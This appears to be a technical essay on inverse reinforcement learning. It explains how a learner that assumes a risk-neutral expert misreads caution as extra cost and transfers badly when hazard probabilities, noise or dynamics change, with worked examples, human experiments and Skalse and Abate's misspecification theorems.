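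With entropic risk, the price that matches the expert changes with every change in probability. For a fall that costs 100, the expert's value for the ledge is

2 + (1/θ) log(1 + p(exp(100θ) − 1)).

The next table uses θ = 0.05. The learner again observes the expert at a fall probability of 0.02 and attributes the whole surcharge to the outcome, so it assigns a cost of 1,373 to a fall everywhere.

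| Chance of a fall | Expert's value for the ledge | Fall cost that matches the expert | Learner's value for the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 7.2 | 2,584 | 4.7 |
| 0.02 | 29.5 | 1,373 | 29.5 |
| 0.2 | 70.3 | 342 | 276.7 |

When the probability of a fall is 0.002, the learner is too bold. For example, it crosses a ledge that the expert avoids when the alternative costs 6. At a probability of 0.2 it is too timid, and avoids a ledge that the expert crosses when the alternative costs 100. The matching cost approaches its upper limit of about 2,948 as falls become extremely rare, and decreases towards the true cost of 100 as they become certain.

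These changing fall costs matter for a guarantee in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The guarantee is that when an expert doesn't quite fit the learner's model, the learned reward will transfer about as well as the expert performs. The proof assumes that one reward, close to the true one, explains the expert under every set of transition probabilities considered. An expert who is just noisier than the learner assumes can satisfy this condition, because the extra noise has the same effect as rescaling the reward. The entropic walker cannot satisfy it if only the fall cost is adjustable, since each row of the table needs a different fall cost. For the CVaR walker, a single reward works on every hill where the chance of a fall is at most 10%, but it sets the fall cost at ten times its true value, so it is not close to the true reward.

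### The direction of the error in general

Both examples follow a rule that covers a large family of cautious experts. Insurers often price a risk by distorting its probability. A distortion function g turns a probability into a weight. *Pricing and Capital Allocation for Multiline Insurance Firms With Finite Assets* (Major and Mildenhall, 2020) requires g to be increasing and concave, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, so g(p) is at least p. Someone who uses the distortion treats a loss of L with probability p as a sure loss of g(p)L. *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) shows that for CVaR, g rises in a straight line until the probability reaches the tail level, then stays at 1. In the notation used here, g(p) = min(p/α, 1).

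Suppose that the learner sees the expert at a fall probability of p₀ and puts the whole surcharge on the outcome. To match the expert there, it needs a fall cost F with p₀F = g(p₀)L, so

F = L × g(p₀)/p₀.

At a new probability p, the learner values the hazard at pF and the expert values it at g(p)L. The difference is

pF − g(p)L = pL × (g(p₀)/p₀ − g(p)/p).

The sign therefore depends on whether the ratio g(p)/p rises or falls. If p is smaller than p₀, it lies on the line between 0 and p₀, a fraction p/p₀ of the way along. A concave function lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, and g(0) = 0, so

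g(p) ≥ (p/p₀) g(p₀).

Dividing by p gives g(p)/p ≥ g(p₀)/p₀. The learner therefore gives the hazard no more weight than the expert does, and is too bold unless the weights are equal. If p is larger than p₀, the same argument with p and p₀ swapped shows that the learner is too timid or exactly right. The learner and expert agree when p and p₀ both lie in a range that starts at zero and over which g is a straight line, as with CVaR below α.

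Demonstrations collected where accidents are common can leave the learner less cautious than the demonstrator where accidents are rarer. If the CVaR walker demonstrates on a ledge with a 30% chance of a fall, the matching fall cost is 333. Using that figure, the learner calculates a cost of 8.7 for crossing the 2% ledge. It crosses because the detour costs 10, whereas the walker would take the detour.

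Entropic risk does not belong to the distortion family, as *Dynamic Reinsurance in Discrete Time Minimizing the Insurer's Cost of Capital* (2020) points out, so it needs a separate argument. The weight it gives to a probability depends on the size of the loss. With θ = 0.05, a 2% chance gets a weight of 0.27 if a fall costs 100 but only 0.08 if it costs 50. For a fall of any fixed cost, however, the expert's value for the hazard is the logarithm of a linear function of p. This value is concave in p and zero when p is zero, so the same proof applies.

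A surcharge on the approach follows a different rule. The learner adds a fixed (g(p₀) − p₀)L to the step and then charges the true average cost of falling. Its value exceeds the expert's by

L × [(g(p₀) − p₀) − (g(p) − p)].

The difference g(p) − p is concave and equals zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so it rises to a peak and then falls. For CVaR at α = 0.1, the peak is at a 10% chance of a fall. A learner trained at 2% is too timid below 2% and above 82%, and too bold in between. So for moderate changes in a rare hazard, a surcharge on the approach produces the opposite errors to a surcharge on the outcome.

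### Other cautious experts who fit the same data

The learner has difficulty because it has seen only one point on the expert's curve. According to a theorem in *Portfolio optimization in incomplete markets and price constraints determined by maximum entropy* (2025), a person values a loss of 1 with probability p at exactly g(p), so knowing that value for every p determines the whole distortion. The 2% ledge gives only g(0.02) = 0.2. A learner that puts the surcharge on the outcome draws a straight line through this point and the origin, while one that puts it on the approach draws a line through this point with a slope of 1.

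Knowing that the walker is cautious isn't enough to identify the right distortion curve. Major and Mildenhall also list g(p) = pʳ. With r = 0.41, a walker using this distortion assigns the 2% ledge a cost of 22, as the CVaR walker does. But the pʳ walker assigns the 8% ledge a cost of about 37, compared with 82 for the CVaR walker. If the alternative costs 50, only the pʳ walker takes the 8% ledge.

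Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for experts who maximize the expected utility of total reward. Even when the learner knows the reward, two utility functions can both explain the expert's behavior in one environment but share no optimal policy after the transition probabilities change. A learner that models caution and sees demonstrations only from hazards with the same probability can therefore still perform badly when that probability changes.

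### Drivers at a yellow light

An experiment suggests that the error can matter in practice. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 online participants to imagine returning a rental car and coming to a yellow light. Running a red light would bring a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The light had a 95% chance of turning red in one version and a 5% chance in the other. Stopping had the lower average cost only in the 95% version, but most participants stopped in both.

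Kwon and colleagues fitted these choices with the noisily rational model and with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioral economics that distorts both probabilities and rewards. The two models predicted equally well at 95%, but prospect theory predicted much better at 5%. Noise alone cannot produce a preference for the option with the lower expected reward, just as it could not explain a walker who usually takes the detour.

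A learner free to adjust the price of a ticket could have matched people's choices in either version, but a price learned from one would not always have predicted choices in the other. With a 95% chance of a ticket, driving on costs $475 on average, so the true price of $500 explains why people stopped. With a 5% chance, the same price gives an average of $25, which must be less than the late fine because driving on was the cheaper choice. The learner would therefore predict that people drive on, when most of them stopped. This is the error expected from the proof when a hazard becomes rarer. It is calculated from the experiment's setup and was not tested, since both models were fitted to each version separately.

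When one option was much better on average, people picked it 93% of the time. This fits the earlier observation that a wrong value for the ledge does no harm unless the alternative's cost lies between the learner's value and the expert's.

Prospect theory also shows where the general rule stops. Its weights are too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones, so its curve is not concave all the way. Kwon and colleagues give the weight on a loss as

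w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

With an illustrative value of δ = 0.7, a 5% chance gets a weight of 11% and a 95% chance gets 86%. The ratio w(p)/p falls until p reaches about 75% and then rises, so the rule holds for changes that stay below that point and reverses for changes that stay above it. Most hazards that make people cautious have probabilities far below 75%.

### A second hazard

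Real paths usually have more than one danger, and a change in one can spoil the price that the learner has put on another. Suppose that the ledge keeps its 2% chance of a fall and also has a separate 20% chance of a stumble, which costs 20. No crossing includes both. The worst tenth of crossings now consists of all the falls and enough of the stumbles to fill the remaining 8%. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extends CVaR to discrete losses like these. Leaving out the effort of 2, the expert's value is

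(0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 20)/0.1 = 36.

The pessimistic distribution raises the chance of a fall from 2% to 20%, a factor of 10, and the chance of a stumble from 20% to 80%, a factor of 4. A learner that multiplies each outcome's cost by its factor assigns a cost of 1,000 to a fall and 80 to a stumble. Its expected cost is 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 80 = 36, which matches the expert's.

Now someone puts up a net that prevents falls. The worst tenth of crossings then consists entirely of stumbles, and the expert's value is 20. The learner still assigns a cost of 80 to a stumble, so its value is 0.2 × 80 = 16. With the effort included, the ledge has a cost of 22 for the expert and 18 for the learner, so the learner crosses when the alternative costs 20 and the expert does not. The learned cost of a stumble is now too low, even though nothing about stumbling has changed. The learner also overestimates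 the benefit of the net, which it puts at 20 when the expert's figure is 16.

The cause is that the expert's weight on a stumble depends on how much of the worst tenth the falls already fill. Major and Mildenhall's account of insurance in layers makes this easy to see. Any accident costs at least 20, and the chance of one is 22%. A fall costs another 80, and its chance is 2%. Applying the distortion to each layer gives

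20 × g(0.22) + 80 × g(0.02) = 20 × 1 + 80 × 0.2 = 36.

The weight on the stumble is therefore g(0.22) − g(0.02) = 0.8. Without the fall, it is g(0.2) = 1. For any concave g, a lesser hazard has at least as much weight alone as it has alongside a worse one. If the worse hazard is removed, the learned cost of the lesser one is therefore either too low or still correct. Removing the stumble causes no error here, because the fall keeps its factor of 10 and both the expert and the learner assign it a cost of 20.

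A learner that puts the whole surcharge on the approach errs in the other direction. It needs a step cost of 32 to match the expert when both hazards are present. After the net goes up, its estimated cost for the ledge is 32 + 0.2 × 20 = 36, compared with 22 for the expert, so it avoids the ledge in many cases where the expert would cross.

The second hazard also narrows the range of probabilities over which penalties on outcomes transfer exactly. When a fall was the only danger, the penalty of 1,000 was correct up to a 10% chance of falling. With the stumble added, raising the chance of a fall from 2% to 8% brings the expert's value to 84 and the learner's to 96, again excluding effort. For CVaR, weighting every accident by a factor of 10 is correct only while the chance of having any accident stays at or below α. A path with many small dangers can exceed that limit even if each danger is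 rare.

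## Predicting the errors when noise or dynamics change

Many tasks require a series of small corrections rather than the avoidance of a single accident. A driver in gusty wind, for example, keeps adjusting the steering, and any caution shows in the size of the adjustments. Control engineers usually model such tasks with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, which give an exact formula for the best action. A risk-neutral learner can fit a cautious driver perfectly in this model as well, but it then steers wrongly when the wind changes, and sometimes when the car's dynamics change.

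### One correction in gusty wind

A car is a distance x from the center of its lane. The driver applies a steering effort u, then a gust w pushes the car sideways, so the next position is x + u + w. The gust is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The total cost is q times the square of the next position plus r times the square of the effort.

Write m = x + u for the position the driver aims at. The average cost is

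qm² + qσ² + ru².

The gusts add qσ² to the expected cost whatever the driver does, so they don't change a risk-neutral driver's optimal effort, u = −qx/(q + r). With q = r = 1, the driver corrects half of the deviation however strong the gusts are.

The cautious driver minimizes the entropic risk, (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ)], where Z is the total cost. This requires the average of exp(θq(m + w)²) over the normal distribution. Completing the square in w gives

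E[exp(θq(m + w)²)] = (1 − 2θqσ²)^(−1/2) × exp(θqm²/(1 − 2θqσ²)),

provided that 2θqσ² is below 1. Taking the logarithm, dividing by θ and adding the effort gives the risk-adjusted cost:

[q/(1 − 2θqσ²)]m² + ru² − (1/(2θ)) log(1 − 2θqσ²).

The last term doesn't depend on u. The rest is what a risk-neutral driver would minimize if the cost of position were

q̃ = q/(1 − 2θqσ²)

instead of q. A learner that knows r and assumes risk neutrality therefore infers q̃. If it knows q and has to infer r, it concludes that effort is cheap, because the correction depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

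With q = r = 1 and θ = 0.2, a driver in gusts of variance 1 corrects 62.5% of each deviation, and the learner infers a position cost of 1/0.6 = 1.67. This would count as a success by a common standard. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) calls a learned cost equivalent to the expert's if it leads to the same gain, which is the effort applied per unit of deviation. The cost of 1.67 passes that test, but only at the noise level of the demonstrations:

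| Noise variance σ² | Position cost that fits the expert | Expert corrects | Learner corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 (training) | 1.67 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 5 | 83% | 62.5% |
| 2.4 | 25 | 96% | 62.5% |

In still air the learner steers too hard, which raises the cost by about 6%. At σ² = 2 it steers too gently, which makes the part of the cost that depends on steering 31% higher than necessary by the expert's risk-adjusted standard.

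In the table, the expert's ratio of uncorrected share to corrected share is r/q − 2θrσ², so it falls linearly as the variance σ² rises, here from 1 to 0.6 to 0.2. The learner's ratio stays at 0.6.

Under the pessimistic reading of entropic risk, the expert reacts to noise because a wider spread of gusts makes a bad one more plausible, and a cautious driver prepares for it. When the car is 1 unit off center and σ² = 1, the cautious driver applies the same effort as a risk-neutral driver who knows that a gust of 0.25 is about to push the car further out. At σ² = 2, the equivalent gust is 0.67.

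### How this differs from a change in hazard

In the ledge problem, a learner with the surcharge on the fall was too bold when falls became rarer and too timid when they became more common. The errors are reversed in the steering problem. The learner's steering doesn't react to noise at all, so it is too timid when noise decreases and too bold when noise increases.

The placement of the surcharge doesn't affect steering when only the noise changes, though it mattered a great deal on the ledge. The learner can add 0.67 times the square of the next position, a surcharge on the outcome, or 0.67(x + u)², a surcharge on the approach. Either way, it corrects 62.5% at every noise level.

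A learner that matches the expert's steering exactly can still misjudge whether to set out. Suppose the car starts in the center of the lane, so no correction is needed. One gust of variance 1 has an average cost of 1, but the logarithmic term in the formula raises the expert's risk-adjusted cost to 1.28. The learner, with a position cost of 1.67, expects a cost of 1.67. If waiting for the wind to drop costs 1.5, the expert drives and the learner waits, even though nothing has changed since training. At σ² = 2, the expert's cost is 4.02 and the learner's is 3.33, so the learner is more willing to drive than the expert. Steering data can't correct this mistake because the logarithmic term doesn't affect steering.

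All of this assumes that the noise is added to the position. If the noise also scales with the driver's effort, as when turning the wheel harder makes the result less predictable, a risk-neutral driver responds to it. With a next position of x + u(1 + ε), where ε has variance 0.5, the risk-neutral driver corrects 40% instead of 50%. Singh and colleagues tested their risk-sensitive learner on a related one-step problem, in which chance alters the dynamics. In a simulation with ten state variables and five controls, the learner closely recovered the expert's risk envelope from about 20 sampled states.

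### When the expert's risk becomes infinite

At σ² = 2.5, the quantity 2θqσ² reaches 1 and the formula for q̃ divides by zero. The exponential of the squared deviation then grows as fast as the normal distribution's tails shrink, so its average is infinite for every choice of u, and the expert's criterion can no longer rank efforts. Just below 2.5, the expert corrects almost the whole deviation. The learner still corrects 62.5% at 2.5 and above.

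*Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2021) calls it "neurotic breakdown" when the risk is finite at one level of risk aversion but infinite at a higher one. More noise has the same effect as more risk aversion, because the threshold depends on the product θσ². *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) gives the corresponding condition for longer problems and adds that the risk is always finite if the dynamics are bounded.

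The breakdown comes from combining a squared cost that never levels off with gusts that have no maximum size. It doesn't describe anything that would happen to a driver, because a real car can't be blown infinitely far. Predictions near the threshold depend heavily on these two idealizations, so someone who needs to know what a cautious expert would do in such wind should model the edge of the road and the largest plausible gust.

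### Two corrections in a row

Changing the car instead of the wind causes no error in the one-step problem if the learner has put the surcharge on the next position. Suppose a worn steering rack halves the effect of each unit of effort, so that the next position is x + 0.5u + w. The formula for q̃ doesn't depend on steering power, so the learner and the expert both apply an effort of 0.59 per unit of deviation. A learner with a surcharge fixed at 0.67(x + u)² applies 0.61 instead, because x + u is no longer where the driver is aiming.

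With two corrections, even a surcharge on the position goes wrong. Let a gust follow each correction, and let each resulting position cost q times its square. Set q = r = 1, θ = 0.1 and σ² = 1. The expert's plan comes from working backwards:

1. For the last correction, the effective position cost is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. The expert corrects 1.25/2.25, or 56%, of the deviation.
2. Starting that correction at position x therefore has a risk-adjusted cost of 0.556x², plus a constant. Being at x already costs x², so a deviation after the first gust costs 1.556x² in all.
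3. The first gust makes this total uncertain, and the entropic rule raises it to 1.556/(1 − 0.2 × 1.556) = 2.258. The expert corrects 2.258/3.258, or 69%, of the initial deviation.

*Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Xu, Gao and He, 2024) gives the general matrix version, which Jacobson derived in 1973. In the notation used here, the method replaces the cost P of later deviations with P/(1 − 2θσ²P) at each step before computing the effort. Xu and colleagues note that engineers also treat nonlinear problems this way, by solving a series of linear approximations.

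A risk-neutral learner that assumes the same position cost at both steps can't reproduce this plan:

| Position cost after the first gust | Position cost after the second gust | First correction | Last correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: 1 | 1 | 69% | 56% |
| Risk-neutral driver: 1 | 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Learner: 1.25 | 1.25 | 64% | 56% |
| Learner: 1.64 | 1.64 | 69% | 62% |
| Learner: 1.70 | 1.25 | 69% | 56% |

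A cost of 1.64 fits the first correction and 1.25 fits the last. Only the learner in the bottom row, which has a separate cost for each step, matches both. An engineer might read its costs as evidence that the driver cares more about being in the lane early on, although the true cost is the same at every step.

The general surcharge formula explains the difference, since the extra cost at each step depends on how much a bad gust would raise later costs. Before the last gust, a deviation of x leads only to a cost of x², but before the first it also leads to the cost of steering back and the risk of failing to. The learner's surcharge of 0.70 on the first position therefore includes an assumption about how well the driver can steer afterwards.

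The next table shows the first effort, per unit of initial deviation, when the steering changes but the noise doesn't. The learner keeps its costs of 1.70 and 1.25.

| Steering | Expert's first effort | Learner's first effort |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Half the power at both steps | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Twice the power at both steps | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Full power at the first step, none at the second | 0.80 | 0.75 |

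With half the power, the expert's effort of 0.89 removes 44% of the deviation and the learner's effort of 0.80 removes 40%. Later corrections are harder, so a bad first gust does more damage. The surcharge needed to match the expert rises from 0.70 to 1.25, but the learner still adds 0.70. The learner's last correction is still right because nothing follows it.

The bottom row isolates the cause because the first step works exactly as it did in training, and the driver only knows that the steering will fail afterwards. A risk-neutral learner accounts for this in its estimate of later costs and steers harder than before, but not hard enough, because the surcharge should also have grown.

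A longer task also reaches the point of breakdown at a lower noise variance. At θ = 0.1, the risk for a driver with one correction is finite up to a noise variance of 5. The limit is about 2.9 with two corrections and about 2.2 with half the steering power.

### An experiment on people's corrections

These predictions matter only if people's corrections depend on noise. Braun, Nagengast and Wolpert report in *Risk-sensitivity in sensorimotor control* that most earlier studies of movement supported the idea that people maximize expected utility, but they point out elsewhere that previous optimal-control studies hadn't varied the noise systematically. The older evidence is therefore weak on this question, because at a single noise level the cautious driver can't be distinguished from a risk-neutral one with a higher position cost.

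*Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010) reports an experiment very close to the steering problem. Six people used the handle of a robot arm to guide a virtual ball towards a target line 15 cm away. Moving the hand left or right applied a force to the ball, while random forces pushed it sideways during its one-second trip. Participants lost points for the square of the force they used and for the square of the ball's final distance from the center of the line. The screen showed both penalties, and the experimenters told participants to keep their average total low.

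The experiment combined two noise levels with two penalties for effort. Left alone, the ball would miss by five times as much on average at the high noise level as at the low one. Each person completed 350 trials in each of the four conditions, and Nagengast and colleagues analyzed the last 250. They measured how the ball's position and velocity at 0.75 seconds predicted the force applied at 0.9 seconds, a gap that allows for human reaction time.

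Under high noise, five of the six people responded significantly more strongly to the same position when the effort cost was low, and four did when it was high. The response to velocity didn't change significantly, but the cautious model predicts only a small change there. Effort also made up a larger share of people's total cost in the noisier condition, which the cautious model predicts and the risk-neutral one does not. For five of the six, the risk parameter estimated at one effort cost was consistent with the estimate at the other.

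A risk-neutral learner trained on the low-noise trials would have predicted the same responses at high noise. For most participants, its predicted corrections would have been too weak, which is the same direction of error as in the steering table. Nagengast and colleagues didn't train such a learner, so this is an inference from the measured responses.

The experimenters tested several other explanations. People might have adjusted incompletely to the mapping from hand movement to force, which the experimenters changed between noise levels to keep hand movements similar in size. The first 15 trials showed no effect of which mapping a person had met first, but with three people in each group, only a large effect would have been visible. Simulations of a risk-neutral controller with delayed and imprecise vision didn't reproduce the results.

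People may privately dislike large misses more than the points imply, and this is harder to rule out. A risk-neutral person whose cost includes the fourth power of the miss also corrects more when noise increases, because the average of (m + w)⁴ contains the term 6σ²m². Nagengast and colleagues reject costs that level off for large errors, which would have the opposite effect, but they acknowledge that their conclusion depends on squared costs.

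A learner could exploit the same loophole by keeping the true position cost of 1 in the one-step problem and adding 0.11 times the fourth power of the next position. For small deviations, it would then match the expert at σ² = 0 and σ² = 1, and at σ² = 2 it would correct 70% of the deviation, which is closer to the expert's 83% than 62.5% is. For large deviations, it would correct too much even in training, because the expert always corrects the same fraction.

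### Later studies and competing explanations

*The nervous system tunes sensorimotor gains when reaching in variable mechanical environments* (Maurus, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest later test. Participants reached for a target 15 cm away while a robot applied a random torque to the elbow that changed every 25 milliseconds. In the first experiment, with 16 people, the torques had a standard deviation of 1 newton-meter. In the second, 28 people experienced torques with standard deviations of both 1 and 2 newton-meters. On some trials the robot instead applied the same fixed push, so that responses could be compared fairly. This push moved the hand less when people were used to random torques, and least when they were used to the more variable ones.

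Stiffer muscles could have produced that result without any change in how people respond to errors. Maurus and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment, with 26 people, in which the cursor jumped 4 cm sideways on the screen. Muscle stiffness does not counter a cursor jump, yet people again pushed back harder after experiencing more variable torques. The earlier evidence that corrections grow with noise came from six people, and the three experiments together make that claim much more likely to be true.

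Maurus and colleagues attribute the change to robust control instead of an aversion to variable costs. A robust controller prepares for harmful disturbances without relying on their probabilities. The two theories are closely related mathematically, and Nagengast and colleagues accept that their own results could be evidence for either, but the theories make different predictions about transfer. In the pessimistic reading of the entropic driver, imagining a large gust carries a penalty that shrinks as σ² rises. A robust controller with a fixed penalty would correct the same fraction in any wind, so the learned cost of 1.67 would transfer perfectly. Maurus and colleagues found that responses increased with the variability of the torques, which counts against such a fixed strategy. A learner with a fixed quadratic cost will miss that increase, whatever its cause.

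People may also react to recent surprises more than to the long-run level of noise. In two experiments in *Robust Control in Human Reaching Movements* (2019), people moved faster and responded more strongly to pushes after a single unpredictable disturbance. The entropic driver, who already knows σ², has no reason to react to one gust. *When anticipation is not enough*, a study of 34 people, found that unpredictable forces also led them to adapt during the movement. Their movements mostly showed signs of robust control early in each reach and adaptation later. A model with one constant risk parameter leaves out both effects.

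Some results don't fit the pattern. In *The Sensorimotor System Modulates Muscular Co-Contraction Relative to Visuomotor Feedback Responses* (Calalo, Roth and colleagues, 2023), people guided a cursor through a narrow channel while the screen exaggerated the variability of their movements. They tensed opposing muscles more, which steadies the hand, but their responses to visual errors didn't change. This conflicts only partly with the other experiments, because the variability came from people's own movements and not from an outside force. Still, it shows that people can be careful by tensing their muscles, which a learner that observes only steering would miss.

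*Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances* (Liu, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. Twenty-four people sat on a moving platform and used a steering wheel to keep a cartoon car on a narrow, medium or wide road while random motions pushed them sideways. A driver who weighs effort against error should steer harder on the narrow road, where errors matter more. The strength of people's corrections didn't differ detectably between road widths, though their timing differed slightly. They stayed on the narrow road 76% of the time and on the wide one 94%.

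Liu and colleagues kept the noise the same throughout, so their study doesn't contradict the finding that noise changes corrections, but it does cast doubt on the assumption that people work out a new best policy whenever a task changes. If drivers carry old habits into a new situation, the expert's figures in the steering tables describe what would suit their attitude to risk, which may differ from what they actually do.

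### Risk attitudes that vary with the task

People don't always move cautiously. Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, asked people to choose between a movement that took a fixed effort and a gamble on an easier or a harder one. Of the 14 people analyzed, nine accepted a higher average effort for the chance of an easy movement, two avoided variable effort, and three were indistinguishable from risk-neutral. For someone who seeks risk, θ is negative and the learned cost is too low. In the one-step steering problem with θ = −0.2 and σ² = 1, the driver corrects 42% of the deviation, and the learner infers a position cost of 0.71 when the true cost is 1.

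Practice doesn't necessarily remove these risk attitudes. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* (Ota, Shinya and Kudo, 2016), people made 2,250 attempts at a timing task in which the best aim depended on how variable their timing was. Their scores rose and their timing became steadier, but they remained consistently too risky or too cautious. Risk-neutral inverse reinforcement learning may therefore infer as much spurious cost from the demonstrations of well-practiced experts as from those of beginners.

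The setting can also change a person's attitude to risk. The review *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* describes people who made choices about whole-body movements on the ground and again on a platform 0.8 m high. On the platform, they gave more weight to small chances of a loss and chose more cautiously. In the steering model, with q and r fixed, the correction depends only on the product θσ². Doubling θ at a variance of 1 raises the expert's correction from 62.5% to 83%, as does doubling the variance. An observer who sees only the stronger steering can't tell whether the driver has become more risk-averse or the wind has picked up.

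## Separating misread caution from ordinary ambiguity about rewards

A learned reward can fail in a new environment even when the expert is risk-neutral. Several rewards usually explain the same behavior, and the learner may pick one that stops agreeing with the true reward once the transitions change. A failed transfer alone is therefore not evidence of misread caution. The ledge example contains both problems. The learner assigns the ledge a penalty of 22 instead of 4 because it misreads caution, but even if the walker had been risk-neutral, the learner would have had to divide the penalty between the step and the fall.

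### Changes to a reward that leave behavior alone

Suppose a risk-neutral commuter can take a train or cycle. The train has a 20% chance of running late. A punctual trip costs 5 and a late one 15, so the train costs 7 on average. Cycling always costs 7.5. The commuter usually takes the train but sometimes errs, so a learner that knows the cost of cycling can recover the 7 from the commuter's choices. If a is the cost of a punctual trip and b the cost of a late one, the learner knows only that

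0.8a + 0.2b = 7.

The true costs satisfy this equation, but so do a = 8 and b = 3, which would describe someone who enjoys being late. Skalse and Abate call changing the costs this way S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. It moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward. It also allows any change to the rewards of transitions that never happen. Moving the surcharge between the ledge step and the fall is another example of S′-redistribution.

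The alternatives come apart on other train lines:

| Chance of a late train | True average cost | Learner with a = 8, b = 3 | Learner with a = 7, b = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.2 (training) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 7 |

The learner in the third column cycles when the train is never late and takes the train when it is late half the time. Both choices are wrong for reasons unrelated to caution.

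Potential shaping moves reward through time instead. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the cost of each transition to

ĉ(s,a,s′) = c(s,a,s′) + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This works like a deposit that the commuter pays on entering a state and gets back on leaving it. Suppose β is 0.9 and Φ is 10 at the station and zero elsewhere. Entering the station then costs 9 more and leaving it costs 10 less. The refund comes one step later, so it is worth 9 at entry and the two changes cancel. If someone plans with a discount factor of 0.5 instead, the refund is worth only 5 at entry, and every route through the station looks 4 more expensive than it is.

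When costs may depend on the next state, shaping remains harmless if transition probabilities change, because the commuter pays each deposit only on entering the state. But many learners allow costs to depend only on the current state and action, so they have to charge the average deposit in advance, using the training probabilities. Suppose boarding the train costs 5, being late costs another 10, and there is no discounting. If 20% of trains run late in training, a deposit of 20 on the late state adds 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the cost of boarding and changes the cost of being late from 10 to −10. The average cost in training is still 9 − 0.2 × 10 = 7. On a line where half the trains run late, the learner estimates the average cost as 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4, when the true average is 5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.

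*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that, for a fixed transition function and discount factor, two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant can turn one into the other.

### What the transfer theorems prove

If the expert fits one of the two noisy expert models, this ambiguity is harmless within the training environment, because any reward that explains the behavior ranks policies there in the same order as the true reward. The optimal-expert model leaves more ambiguity, since two rewards can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently.

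Transfer is different because rewards that explain the same behavior under the training transition function can have different optimal policies under a new one. Skalse and Abate prove this in Theorem 52 for every expert model in which redistribution leaves behavior unchanged, including all three standard ones. The two transition functions need to differ in only one state.

Theorem 53 gives the size of the disagreement. To compare two rewards, Skalse and Abate first remove the differences due to shaping and redistribution in the new environment, then scale both rewards to length one and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For any observed behavior, the rewards consistent with it include pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. This holds for every possible true reward, so an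 engineer can't avoid the problem by arguing that the expert's reward is ordinary. Skalse and Abate prove matching results for a change of discount factor, where shaping causes the disagreement.

They illustrate Theorem 53 with a slippery grid on which an agent that tries to move right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these three moves. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With the signs reversed for moves to the left, both rewards make the agent go right. If the grid stops being slippery, an agent with the second reward goes left.

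Skalse and Abate note that the two theorems no longer apply if the true and learned rewards both depend only on state and action, because redistribution then can't change the reward. However, they also point out that the averaged form of shaping still applies to such rewards. The deposit on the late state shows that this shaping alone can reverse a choice.

### How large the error usually is

The theorems prove that some very bad reward always fits, but not how likely a learner is to return it. When two environments are nearly alike, the bad reward has to be extreme. For example, if each diagonal slip on the grid has a 1% chance instead of a one-in-three chance, the misleading reward must assign 99 to a diagonal.

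The train gives a more general formula. When the chance of a late train changes from 0.2 to p, the learner's error is

(p − 0.2) × ((b − a) − 10),

where 10 is the true difference between a late trip and a punctual one. At p = 0.21, an error of 1 requires a = −15 and b = 95. Simply ruling out negative costs limits b to 35 and a to 8.75, which keeps the error at p = 0.21 to 0.25 or less. At p = 0.5 the same limits allow an error of 7.5, so they help much more with small changes than with large ones.

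According to Skalse and Abate, restricting only the true reward doesn't help, and in most of their results, neither does giving the learner a fixed rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Doing both sometimes helps, provided that the true reward belongs to the permitted set. They suggest a probabilistic version, in which the set contains rewards that are likely in practice, such as simple or sparse ones, but leave its details to future work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they add that their distance is strict and that other measures might support weaker guarantees. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that a wrong model of the expert can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a less wrong model causes smaller ones.

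### When the learner assumes the wrong transitions

A second group of theorems concerns a learner that uses one transition function to interpret an expert who acts under another. Skalse and Abate prove that such a learner can't guarantee that its learned reward is less than 0.5 from the true one, however close the two transition functions are. A distance of 0.5 is large, since the maximum is 1.

Suppose the learner could guarantee a distance of at most ε. Any two rewards that produce the same behavior in the expert's environment would lead the learner to the same answer, so they would lie within 2ε of each other. By Theorem 53, some such pairs are at a distance of 1 when measured in any environment other than the expert's, so ε must be at least 0.5. If someone measures the distance in the expert's own environment, that environment differs from the one the learner assumes, so the learner's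 model is too ambiguous to support the guarantee.

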